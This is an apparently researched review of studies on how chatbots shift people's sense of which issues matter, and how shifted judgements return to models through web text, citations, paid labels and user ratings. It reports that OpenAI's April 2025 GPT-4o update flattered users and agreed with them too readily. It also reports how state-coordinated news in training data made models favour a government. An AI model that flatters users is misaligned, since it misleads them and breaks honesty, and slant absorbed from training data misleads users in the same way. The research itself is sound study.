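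| System | Articles returned | Websites across all topics | Average websites per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |

The difference from Google News in the last column was statistically significant for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude but not for Gemini. The comparison is fairest for GPT-4o-Mini because it returned almost as many articles as Google News. It took them from fewer than half as many websites. Gemini returned about five articles per request, so it could include fewer outlets.

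The models also favoured different kinds of outlet. GPT-4o-Mini linked to right-leaning outlets and to outlets with a good record for accuracy more than Google News did. Claude favoured institutions and civil-society organisations, and Gemini's selection leaned modestly to the left. All three models now have successors, which may select outlets differently.

When a chatbot draws on fewer outlets, fewer editors choose what its users see. Users may still see as many issues, because many outlets cover the same stories. But if one of the chatbot's outlets gives a subject unusual prominence, its users are more likely to notice that subject than people who see 20 outlets.

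To test whether the results depended on who was asking, Minici and colleagues told the models in some requests that the reader was rich or poor, male or female, old or young, and on the left or the right. Their main findings held. This does not necessarily contradict the Norwegian study, because Minici and colleagues named the topic in every request and looked at which outlets the models chose, whereas Geiß looked at which issues the chatbots brought up. A chatbot could suggest different issues to different people and still draw on the same outlets for all of them.

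### What a model includes and what it rates as important

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* used the questions that models' summaries could answer to infer what the models prioritized within a single text. It also asked the models to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5, and gave 18 experts the same task. The texts were clinical trial reports, sections of papers on astrophysics and computational linguistics, and meeting transcripts.

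They then compared the three rankings. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows a baseline that selects or rates information at random.

| Rankings compared | Average across models | GPT-4o | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model includes and what it rates as important | .33 | .50 | .02 |
| What the model rates as important and what experts do | .32 | .53 | .06 |
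| What the model includes and what experts rate as important | .24 | .25 | .22 |

The models' summaries matched the experts' priorities barely better than random selections did. For example, physicians rated the statistical results of a clinical trial 5 out of 5 for importance. The models rated them 4.0 when asked, but the coverage of these results in the summaries came to only 2.5 when the researchers converted it to the same scale.

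Part of the mismatch comes from disagreement among the experts. The average correlation between two experts was .60 for meetings but only .16 for astrophysics, and no model can closely match people who disagree that much. But the models also matched the experts only weakly on meetings and clinical trials, where the experts agreed more. The researchers warn that the experts' ratings are not a gold standard, because the summaries people write may not reflect what they say is important.

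Because of this distinction, two news services could give their readers different priorities while using the same model. News Minimalist asks a model for scores, for example, and another service might ask it for a summary of the day's events. An auditor also can't find out what a model's summaries emphasise just by asking the model what is important. However, the texts in this study were technical, and the models may match readers better on news, which has more familiar conventions.

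### Reading an AI summary of history

Most experiments on how AI answers affect readers measure opinions rather than judgements of importance. They are closer to tests of persuasion than of agenda-setting, but they are still useful evidence for the outward link because they show whether small differences in emphasis affect readers at all.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied such differences in factually accurate texts. Their 1,912 American participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

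The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the summaries. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the ordinary AI version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it political opinions from survey data so that it framed the events in a liberal or conservative way. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

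| Summary | Average opinion after reading | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. The ordinary AI summary moved opinions by about a seventh of a standard deviation, half the effect of the deliberately liberal version. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

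The evidence that the ordinary summary moved readers is weaker than the evidence that the liberal one did. When the researchers divided readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the liberal version moved all three groups by a similar amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The ordinary version had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had none. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

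Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. If its articles on the two events lean slightly one way, the 0.10 points measure the difference between its slant and GPT-4o's, not GPT-4o's slant alone. The comparison is still practical because many people who now ask a chatbot about history would once have read Wikipedia.

### Summaries in search results and suggestions while writing

Shu and colleagues gave all their participants something to read, whereas *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw an AI summary in their search results with people who saw none. The summaries covered four publicly debated topics and emphasised either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary had attitudes, intentions and levels of policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the issue and how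 much they trusted AI in general. Participants also found summaries more useful when the text stressed harms to health.

The group without a summary provides a comparison that the Focus Online experiments lacked, but the outcomes were again opinions and intentions, not judgements of importance.

AI systems can also suggest opinions to people who are writing down their own. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 participants by the information scientist Mor Naaman and his team, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote a short essay on a question such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, while for others an AI system suggested ways to finish their sentences. The researchers had instructed the system to favour one side. If a participant typed "In my view",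 it might suggest an argument that the death penalty violates the US constitution.

Afterwards, participants gave their own position on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those who wrote unaided. Even people who had accepted none of the suggestions showed the shift. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A warning that the system could make mistakes did not prevent the effect.

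For someone who would have answered 3 ("not sure") and a system that argues for 5, a shift of almost half a point is nearly a quarter of the distance, which gives a rough estimate of the influence strength. This is below the average weights that Bailey and colleagues found for explicit advice, but nobody in these experiments had asked for advice. The researchers also made the system one-sided on purpose, so the result is better evidence of how people react to a slant than of how often ordinary writing assistants have one.

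### Compared with an ordinary search

The effect of an AI system also depends on what people would otherwise have read. Luettgau and colleagues tested this in randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false claims, along with progressive and conservative opinions, on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics and rated everything again. In the main trial, some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine.

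After researching topics with a chatbot or a search engine, participants believed true claims about them more and false claims less, by almost the same amount with either tool. Their opinions also became somewhat more progressive, with hardly any difference between the tools. Without the search group, researchers might have attributed the whole shift to the chatbots. Chatbot users took an average of 18 minutes for both topics, compared with 20 for search users.

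In a separate trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs. Neither version changed beliefs more than the standard one did. This is hard to reconcile with the findings on biased writing suggestions, but the tasks were different. Participants in the UK trials were looking up specific claims and could ask the chatbot anything, while those in the autocomplete experiments were forming an argument in their own words. The research sessions may also have been too short for the instructions to have much effect.

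The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes from the trials that widespread worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It adds that AI models are becoming more persuasive and that the trials covered only one country and a few models. The comparison with search is also becoming harder, because most search engines now show AI summaries. And since the researchers chose the four topics, participants could not learn from the chatbot which issues they should care about.

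All these experiments measured opinions soon after people read or wrote something. They can't show whether the shifts last a week or build up with daily use, as the network's bias did in the face experiment.

### A survey that asked what was important

No published experiment seems to have asked people to rank issues before and after using a chatbot, as the New Haven researchers did with television news. The closest study is *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025), a Dutch survey from October 2021 about Google Assistant. This voice assistant, a kind of AI system older than chatbots, plays news when a user asks for it. Users can pick the news sources, but most leave the selection to the software.

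The researchers recruited 352 people and grouped them by where they mostly got their news, which was Google Assistant for 112, Facebook for 126 and the website of NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster, for 114. Every day for a week, participants ranked the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers then checked whether each answer was among that day's five most common across all participants or within the participant's own group.

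The researchers expected NOS readers to agree most, because they all see a similar selection by the same editors, and Facebook users to agree least, because each has a personal feed. They expected Google Assistant users to fall in between, but these users agreed least, while Facebook users and NOS readers hardly differed. The data also did not support the researchers' prediction that trust and attention would strengthen the news source's influence on its users.

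*Hey Google, What is in the News?* suggests that Google Assistant may have played different news to different people, depending on details such as location and language. But the participants had chosen their own news sources, so the assistant's users may already have had more varied interests. Some of the differences between the groups were also within the margin of error. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare people's lists with the news they had actually heard. Without that comparison, the level of agreement between users can't show whether a common source influenced their priorities.

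The result raises the possibility that a chatbot gives different groups different scores, whereas the simple model gives everyone the same score *m*. Suppose that two groups of equal size would rate an issue's importance at 60 and 40 without the chatbot's influence, and that a chatbot which knows their politics gives it 80 for the first group and 20 for the second. At an influence strength of 0.3, their ratings become 66 and 34. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 32, but the average is still 50, so a developer would have to keep the groups' ratings separate to see the change.

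## How shifted judgements get into the next training set

The experiments on AI answers tested how AI affects people's judgements. Those judgements can get back into AI models through public text, citations, paid labels and user feedback. For all four, there is good evidence that the records reach AI models or that AI influences the people who produce them, but evidence that both happen in the same record is much harder to find.

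### State-coordinated news in public text

Researchers have traced the route through public text in more detail than any other, although the influence they studied came from a government rather than an AI system. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked news written or selected by the Chinese state as it entered training data and then chatbots' answers. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries approved news and teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

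They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages for training language models. They scored each pair of texts from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two shared. They counted scores as low as 0.2 as matches because a web page also contains advertisements and other text around the article. People who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

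About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched, which is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword, while the share for pages about football or the weather was close to the average. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied much of the wording, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of it.

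Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested what those models had memorized. They picked 20-word phrases distinctive of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data.

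To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, and trained it further on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

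### Different answers in different languages

A model tends to draw more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking each question in two languages. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese politics without knowing which language the question had been in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

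The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them compare more models and countries. The difference between languages was larger in larger models. The judge preferred the Chinese answers in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

This comparison can't separate state influence from everything else that differs between Chinese and English text. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China, whether or not the state has influenced them. The retraining experiment partly addresses this objection, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But the experiment used a small model, and companies that train large models mix their data differently and add many later stages of training.

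Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries besides China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. For each country, they asked the models roughly 134 political questions in both the national language and English. In countries with less media freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were similar or slightly less favourable. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish.

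The commercial models in the published study are now old. Messing, who co-wrote it, repeated the country comparison with current models across 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language. Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones.

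A correlation across countries doesn't show that media control caused the difference, since countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many other ways. The evidence that it did comes mainly from the retraining experiment. Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the study, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the results are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please governments or that governments controlled the media with chatbots in mind.

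### From state scripts to AI-shaped writing

The state-media study therefore shows that a shaped media environment reaches AI models, but not that AI did any of the shaping. The scripts record what officials wanted published, which may differ from what newspaper readers thought. The researchers also measured how favourable the models' answers were to a government, and a model could have become more favourable without ranking any issue as more important.

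Judgements shifted by AI could plausibly take the same route. If people in the autocomplete experiments had published their AI-influenced essays online, a developer could have collected them for training. Kolt and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a growing share of online text comes from AI models, and note that developers still find such text difficult to detect and exclude. But a count of AI-written pages wouldn't measure how many people had changed their minds before writing their own.

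Text matching would probably miss this kind of influence too. Waight and colleagues could trace the scripts because newspapers and websites repeated the wording. If a chatbot persuaded people that water shortages mattered more than inflation, they might write more about water, but each in their own words. Researchers would have to compare how often people wrote about water with and without the chatbot's influence, and they can't make that comparison from an archive of web pages.

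Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text, phrase it consistently, and write in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. AI-assisted writing could meet the first two conditions, because many people use the same few models. The state-coordinated pages made up less than 2% of the Chinese data but nearly a quarter of the pages with certain political keywords. In the simple model, the share *s* of AI-influenced training text could likewise be much higher for one issue than for the web as a whole, so it could matter even if the total share is small.

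### Which papers language models cite

Citations record what researchers consider worth mentioning, although researchers also cite papers to criticise them or acknowledge a routine method. The title of a highly cited paper appears in many other papers, so it appears often in the training data of a language model trained on them. Researchers have therefore asked whether models recommend highly cited papers more than scientists do.

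In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest suitable ones from memory. The papers had all appeared online after the end of GPT-4's training data. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. These had a median of 1,326 more citations than the original references, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

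In a larger study covering every major field, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it for as many references as each paper contained. About 90% of the suggested papers that actually existed were among the most-cited 10% for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the papers' original references.

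More than half of GPT-4o's suggestions did not match any paper in the database, so the researchers could compare citation counts only for the rest. Those may lean towards famous papers, because a model is more likely to get their details right. To try to allow for this, the researchers compared the matching suggestions with only the most-cited of each paper's own references, and GPT-4o's choices still had more citations.

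Newer models have the same tendency. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid single sentences containing citations in 1,746 papers on language processing, and asked six models, including GPT-5.1, to write each missing sentence and choose papers to cite in it. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the original authors' choices for the same kind of sentence. They also chose authors with more distant professional connections to the writer, which could help researchers whose work doesn't circulate among the writer's colleagues.

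The models' sentences were also less critical. About 19% of the human sentences contrasted the cited work with the writer's own or disagreed with it, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. When the human sentence was critical, the models' version supported the cited work in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. A citation count would not show this change, because a paper gains one citation whether the writer praises or disputes it.

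### Preferences that remain when citation counts are hidden

Models might cite famous papers only because search tools or their own memory supply those first. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eleven models random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 on one technical subject. The models saw each paper's real title and abstract, but with invented author names, a changed year and no citation count. They could cite at most ten papers from each set.

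All eleven models favoured much the same papers. Eight experts did the same task for 53 of the sets. On those sets, each model gave between 24.5% and 31.9% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most. The experts together gave 18.9% to their twelve most-cited papers, almost the same as the 18.7% expected if they had chosen at random. One expert completed 41 of the 53 sets, so these results are weak evidence of how experts in general differ from one another.

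The limit of ten was crucial, because in trial runs without a limit the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. News editors face a similar limit when they fill the top of a homepage. Hiding the citation counts doesn't rule out an influence from earlier citations, since the models may have recognised the titles or learned what a well-cited abstract looks like. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the shared preference reflects what scientists have cited before or the models' own judgement of the content.

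The researchers also repeated the task for eleven more rounds, adding 120 model-written papers to the collection after each. By the end, the real papers made up about 8% of the collection and received 15.6% of the citations. This did not test the loop. The researchers always chose the sets at random, so a citation in one round did not make a paper more visible in the next, and nobody trained a new model on the results.

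### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and found 310,957 whose titles or abstracts showed that the research had used AI. They then used a language model to place papers on a kind of map, with papers on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers covered an area whose diameter was 4.63% smaller than that for samples of other papers.

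AI papers also received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. A later system that treats citations as a sign of importance will therefore give AI papers extra weight. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that many researchers were working on the same popular problem with little contact.

Most of these AI tools did not judge which topics were important. The most common methods included programs that sort data into categories or recognise images, and most of the period came before chatbots. Scientists may have used these tools where large datasets already existed, and Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole covers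 4.63% less ground. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

Neither line of research proves a loop. Algaba and colleagues measured what models suggest, but not whether scientists cite those suggestions in their papers. Hao and colleagues studied published papers, but the AI tools used in them mostly did not suggest references or topics. To connect the two, researchers would need to know how many published citations began as a model's suggestion. Suppose authors on their own would give a famous paper 60 of every 100 citations and a lesser-known rival the other 40, while a model recommends the famous one 90 times out of 100. The famous paper would then get 63 citations if one in ten came from the model, and 75 if half did. The next model would learn from a different record in each case, and none of these studies measured which case is closer to reality.

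Some evidence suggests that models pick up the habits of people who add references. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared which sentences people and models chose as needing a citation. The models tended to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "Citation needed" more often than people did. For Llama 70B and DeepSeek, the rate was over 25% higher. The researchers think this reflects the training data, though the models may also have recognised weak claims independently. In either case, the findings don't show that AI had influenced the editors.

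### Paid raters who use AI

Some of the people whom developers pay to label data have AI do the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten summaries of medical research. Using the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, the researchers estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

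Summarising is close to judging importance, because the writer has to decide what to keep. But chatbots summarise easily, and a worker has less reason to use one to pick the better of two answers. The sample was also small, and the study covers the early months of ChatGPT's popularity.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a larger study by the same researchers and others, estimated that about 30% of workers used AI to summarise a text when they were given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries written with AI were of high quality but more alike. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer keywords carrying essential information, so a developer who bans AI may get labels that are more independent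 but worse.

In the simple model, if 30% of workers used AI and all of them copied the output of the system that the developer was about to replace, a constant error would grow by a factor of about 1.4. If 15% did, it would grow by a factor of about 1.2. But workers might use a rival company's model, whose errors would then enter the developer's training data. The developer would not find these errors by looking for patterns typical of its own system.

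Workers who make the final decision themselves can still follow an AI suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers tested language models against these labels, the models appeared more accurate than when tested against labels from people who had worked alone. A developer who relied on the assisted labels would overestimate how well the model matches people's independent judgement, because some of the agreement came from people adopting a model's suggestions.

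These studies show that raters use AI and that its suggestions change their labels, but not how often this happens among raters employed by large AI companies, or how many of the resulting labels end up in commercial training sets. It is therefore plausible that AI influence feeds back into those companies' systems through paid labels, but nobody seems to have measured this directly for judgements of importance.

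### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

User feedback provides the clearest case of a company training on people's reactions to a system already in use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This kind of training teaches a model to produce answers that score higher, and OpenAI combined several scores. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory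 and newer data, so the account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

Some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in a trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor check on training with user ratings, because both depended on whether users liked an answer at the time.

The episode shows that user feedback can reach a model's training and may noticeably change its behaviour. It doesn't show the whole loop, because people probably liked agreement long before they used ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not report that earlier versions had changed what users wanted. Also, users who give a thumbs-up are judging an answer, not how much an issue matters.

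Judgements of importance could still enter the training set through user ratings. Someone who asks for the most important news of the week may approve of a list because it matches her priorities, which the AI's earlier lists may have influenced. Her thumbs-up covers the whole answer, so the developer can't tell whether she liked the choice of stories, their order or the friendly tone. If users give the best ratings to lists they agree with, the model may also learn to give different users different lists, as in the earlier example of two political groups.

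### Permission to train on chats

Besides ratings, chats show which topics users raise, what they ask next and which suggestions they follow. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

AI companies have different rules for training on users' chats. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, which it would then keep for up to five years. OpenAI's policy that year let consumers opt out, but if they rated an answer, the company could still train on the whole conversation. Neither company trained on business customers' chats by default. Companies often change these policies, which can affect how users' judgements get into the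 next training set even if the model stays the same.

The policies show that companies are allowed to use the chats and that most intend to. They don't specify how much of a new model's training comes from chats, which conversations the company selects or what it teaches the model with them. Outsiders can't tell from a policy whether a user's opinion about the most important issue will influence the next model or whether a filter will remove it. Some researchers have looked in public chatbot logs for the whole loop, in which a model shifts users' judgements and those judgements then shape the next model.

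Chats are also riskier than web text as a record of what people consider important. Everyone who produces them has used the product, often many times, so the data include no comparison group of people it hasn't influenced. Web pages come from a mix of heavy AI users and people who don't use AI at all.

### Curated data, experts and automatic checks

Developers remove duplicates and poor pages from their training data, give some sources more weight, and pay specialists for examples. This should reduce the effect of shifted judgements on the next training set, particularly when they contain errors that someone can recognise. But Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a dataset that had already been cleaned and had its duplicates removed. A quality filter may also keep a well-written article that gives an issue too much prominence, because nothing in it is false.

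Older text offers some protection, because people wrote it before chatbots could influence them. If a developer keeps it in every training set, later judgements have less weight than in the simple model. Older text helps most with lasting questions, such as the significance of a historical event. No such text exists for a new war or disease, so an AI system has to learn from people who may already have asked a chatbot about it.

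Expert graders know their subject and may be less likely to accept a poor suggestion. Experts often disagree about importance, however, and the specialists who chose papers for Alemohammad and colleagues showed no detectable shared favourites. Training on such choices might weaken the preferences the models share. But if the experts' labels contain little shared pattern, a model trained on them may exaggerate any slight majority, as the network did in the face experiment.

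Automatic checks weaken the return link most. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works, and the result doesn't depend on what users think. DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way on mathematics and coding. For more general requests, it used models of human preferences because there was no correct answer to check against.

Testing a model's judgements of importance against later events may not remove AI's influence from the training data. A developer could test whether a model predicts how many citations a paper will receive, or whether a story will still be in the news a year later, and a computer can check these predictions automatically. But the citations and news coverage come from scientists and editors, who may have asked an AI model what was important before deciding what to cite or cover.

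## A mathematical model of lock-in and its test in chatbot logs

Lock-in is a state in which a belief or ranking persists regardless of new evidence because the feedback loop keeps confirming it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He, Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner worked out when a chatbot and its users could reach this state, then searched a year of real chats for signs of it. They call the result the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop between people and language models that reinforces what users already believe.

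### Evidence that comes back

In the model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Each of them takes a new measurement every round, with some random error. The people don't talk to one another. The AI receives everyone's current belief, combines these beliefs with its own measurements and sends everyone the result.

A belief consists of an estimate and a degree of confidence, which we can count in measurements. Someone who has measured 100 times and heard nothing from the AI has a confidence of 100. The AI discounts the confidence people report by a factor λ₁, its trust in them, and people discount the AI's by λ₂. With a trust of 1 they accept the reported confidence in full, and with a trust of 0.1 they count ten reported measurements as one. Let *n* be the number of measurements each has taken, *q* each person's confidence and *Q* the AI's. In the next round

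Q′ = n + λ₁(N − 1)q

q′ = n + λ₂Q

People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier. Suppose N is 101, so there are 100 people, and each has a confidence of 100. At a trust of 0.11 each way, the AI counts each person's belief as 11 measurements, for a total of 1,100. Each person then adds 11% of that total, or 121 measurements, to her own. Most of these are new to her, because they come from the other 99 people. But she includes them in her next report to the AI, and they later come back as 146 measurements, which she counts again.

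At a trust of 0.09, the original 100 measurements come back as 81 and then as 66. The echo grows if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

| Trust each way | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | 100 measurements after 1 trip | After 5 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 81 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 121 | 259 | 673 |

A trip takes two rounds, so during ten trips each person takes only 20 new measurements. Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new evidence eventually has almost no effect. Below it, people still count some evidence more than once, but their beliefs converge on the true value. Qiu and colleagues checked this by simulating the equations 15 times at each of three settings. With a product of 0.9, beliefs approached the truth. At 1, beliefs still tended towards the truth,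 but people became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

In this model, a trust of 0.11 is enough for the loop to run away because the AI adds up the confidence of 100 people, whereas the simple linear model required an influence strength of at least 1. For a million users, a trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. For example, five friends may influence a reader more than a poll of five million people. If the AI did the same and gave all its users a combined weight of 1, the size of the group would no longer matter, and the belief would lock in only if people trusted the AI's reports more than their own measurements.

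### How wrong a locked-in belief is

In the preprint's statement of the theorem, μ̂ is a misprint for ν̂. The private estimate μ̂ is the average of a person's own measurements, which approaches the true value μ whatever that person thinks of the AI. The proof is about ν̂, the belief a person forms by combining those measurements with the AI's reports. The theorem should therefore state that, above the threshold, ν̂ has zero probability of converging to μ.

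Even then, it only rules out reaching exactly the right value. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate how large the lasting error would be, but their equations imply that, for 100 people and a trust of 0.11 each way, it is typically about 3% of the error in a single measurement. One person working alone would need nearly 1,300 measurements to be as accurate. Higher trust makes beliefs settle sooner, on less evidence, and so leaves a larger error.

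Lock-in would do more harm if everyone's early measurements were wrong in the same direction, or if the quantity changed after beliefs had settled. The model excludes both, because errors are independent and μ is constant. But the importance of an issue does change, for instance when a mild drought becomes severe. People who had locked in their view of the mild drought would hardly respond to the severe one.

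### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The four topics came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority saw a simulated person's belief and beliefs from the group, then stated its own, and the person updated theirs. In one exchange, a simulated person thought Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority said her decision not to retire reflected resilience, and the person concluded that her resilience justified it.

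A larger model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On the Ginsburg question, beliefs started in two clusters with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were around 0.9. The groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions may have caused much of the convergence. They described the authority to agents as an expert and required agents to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages middle positions. The authority also had to pick one of the existing beliefs, and a group that keeps copying from a fixed stock of beliefs will lose some by chance. Attributing the convergence to the loop would have taken a comparison group whose authority could not see the agents' beliefs. The agents also never received new evidence, so the simulation shows that they came to agree, but not that they would have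 ignored evidence against their shared belief.

In the mathematical model, growing confidence causes the lock-in, but later research on groups of language models suggests another mechanism. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that started mostly wrong about questions with known answers usually ended up confidently wrong, while those that started mostly right converged on the truth. Showing or hiding the other agents' confidence made no difference, so the agents seem to have followed the majority.

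People may also behave differently from 100 copies of one model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### A discarded simulation of importance

An earlier simulation, described in an appendix, came closer to modelling judgements of importance. A hundred simulated users shared a list of 100 statements, ranked from most to least important. Each round, every user asked an AI tutor about a statement on the list, added something they had learned, and could move one item up or down. The tutor could read the current list, so its answers depended on what users had put there. The program then removed items from the bottom until 100 remained.

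In two of the three runs, a single topic took over the whole list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers stopped cutting the list, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the cut was the main cause and dropped the simulation because they wanted to test the feedback between users and AI. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the result is relevant to front pages and search results, which also have limited room. The result also agrees with van de Rijt's finding that a false lead lasts mainly when people can't see the alternatives.

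### A year of chats

For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. A separate website gave users access to the models and recorded their conversations over 12 months. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these probably came from automated programs.

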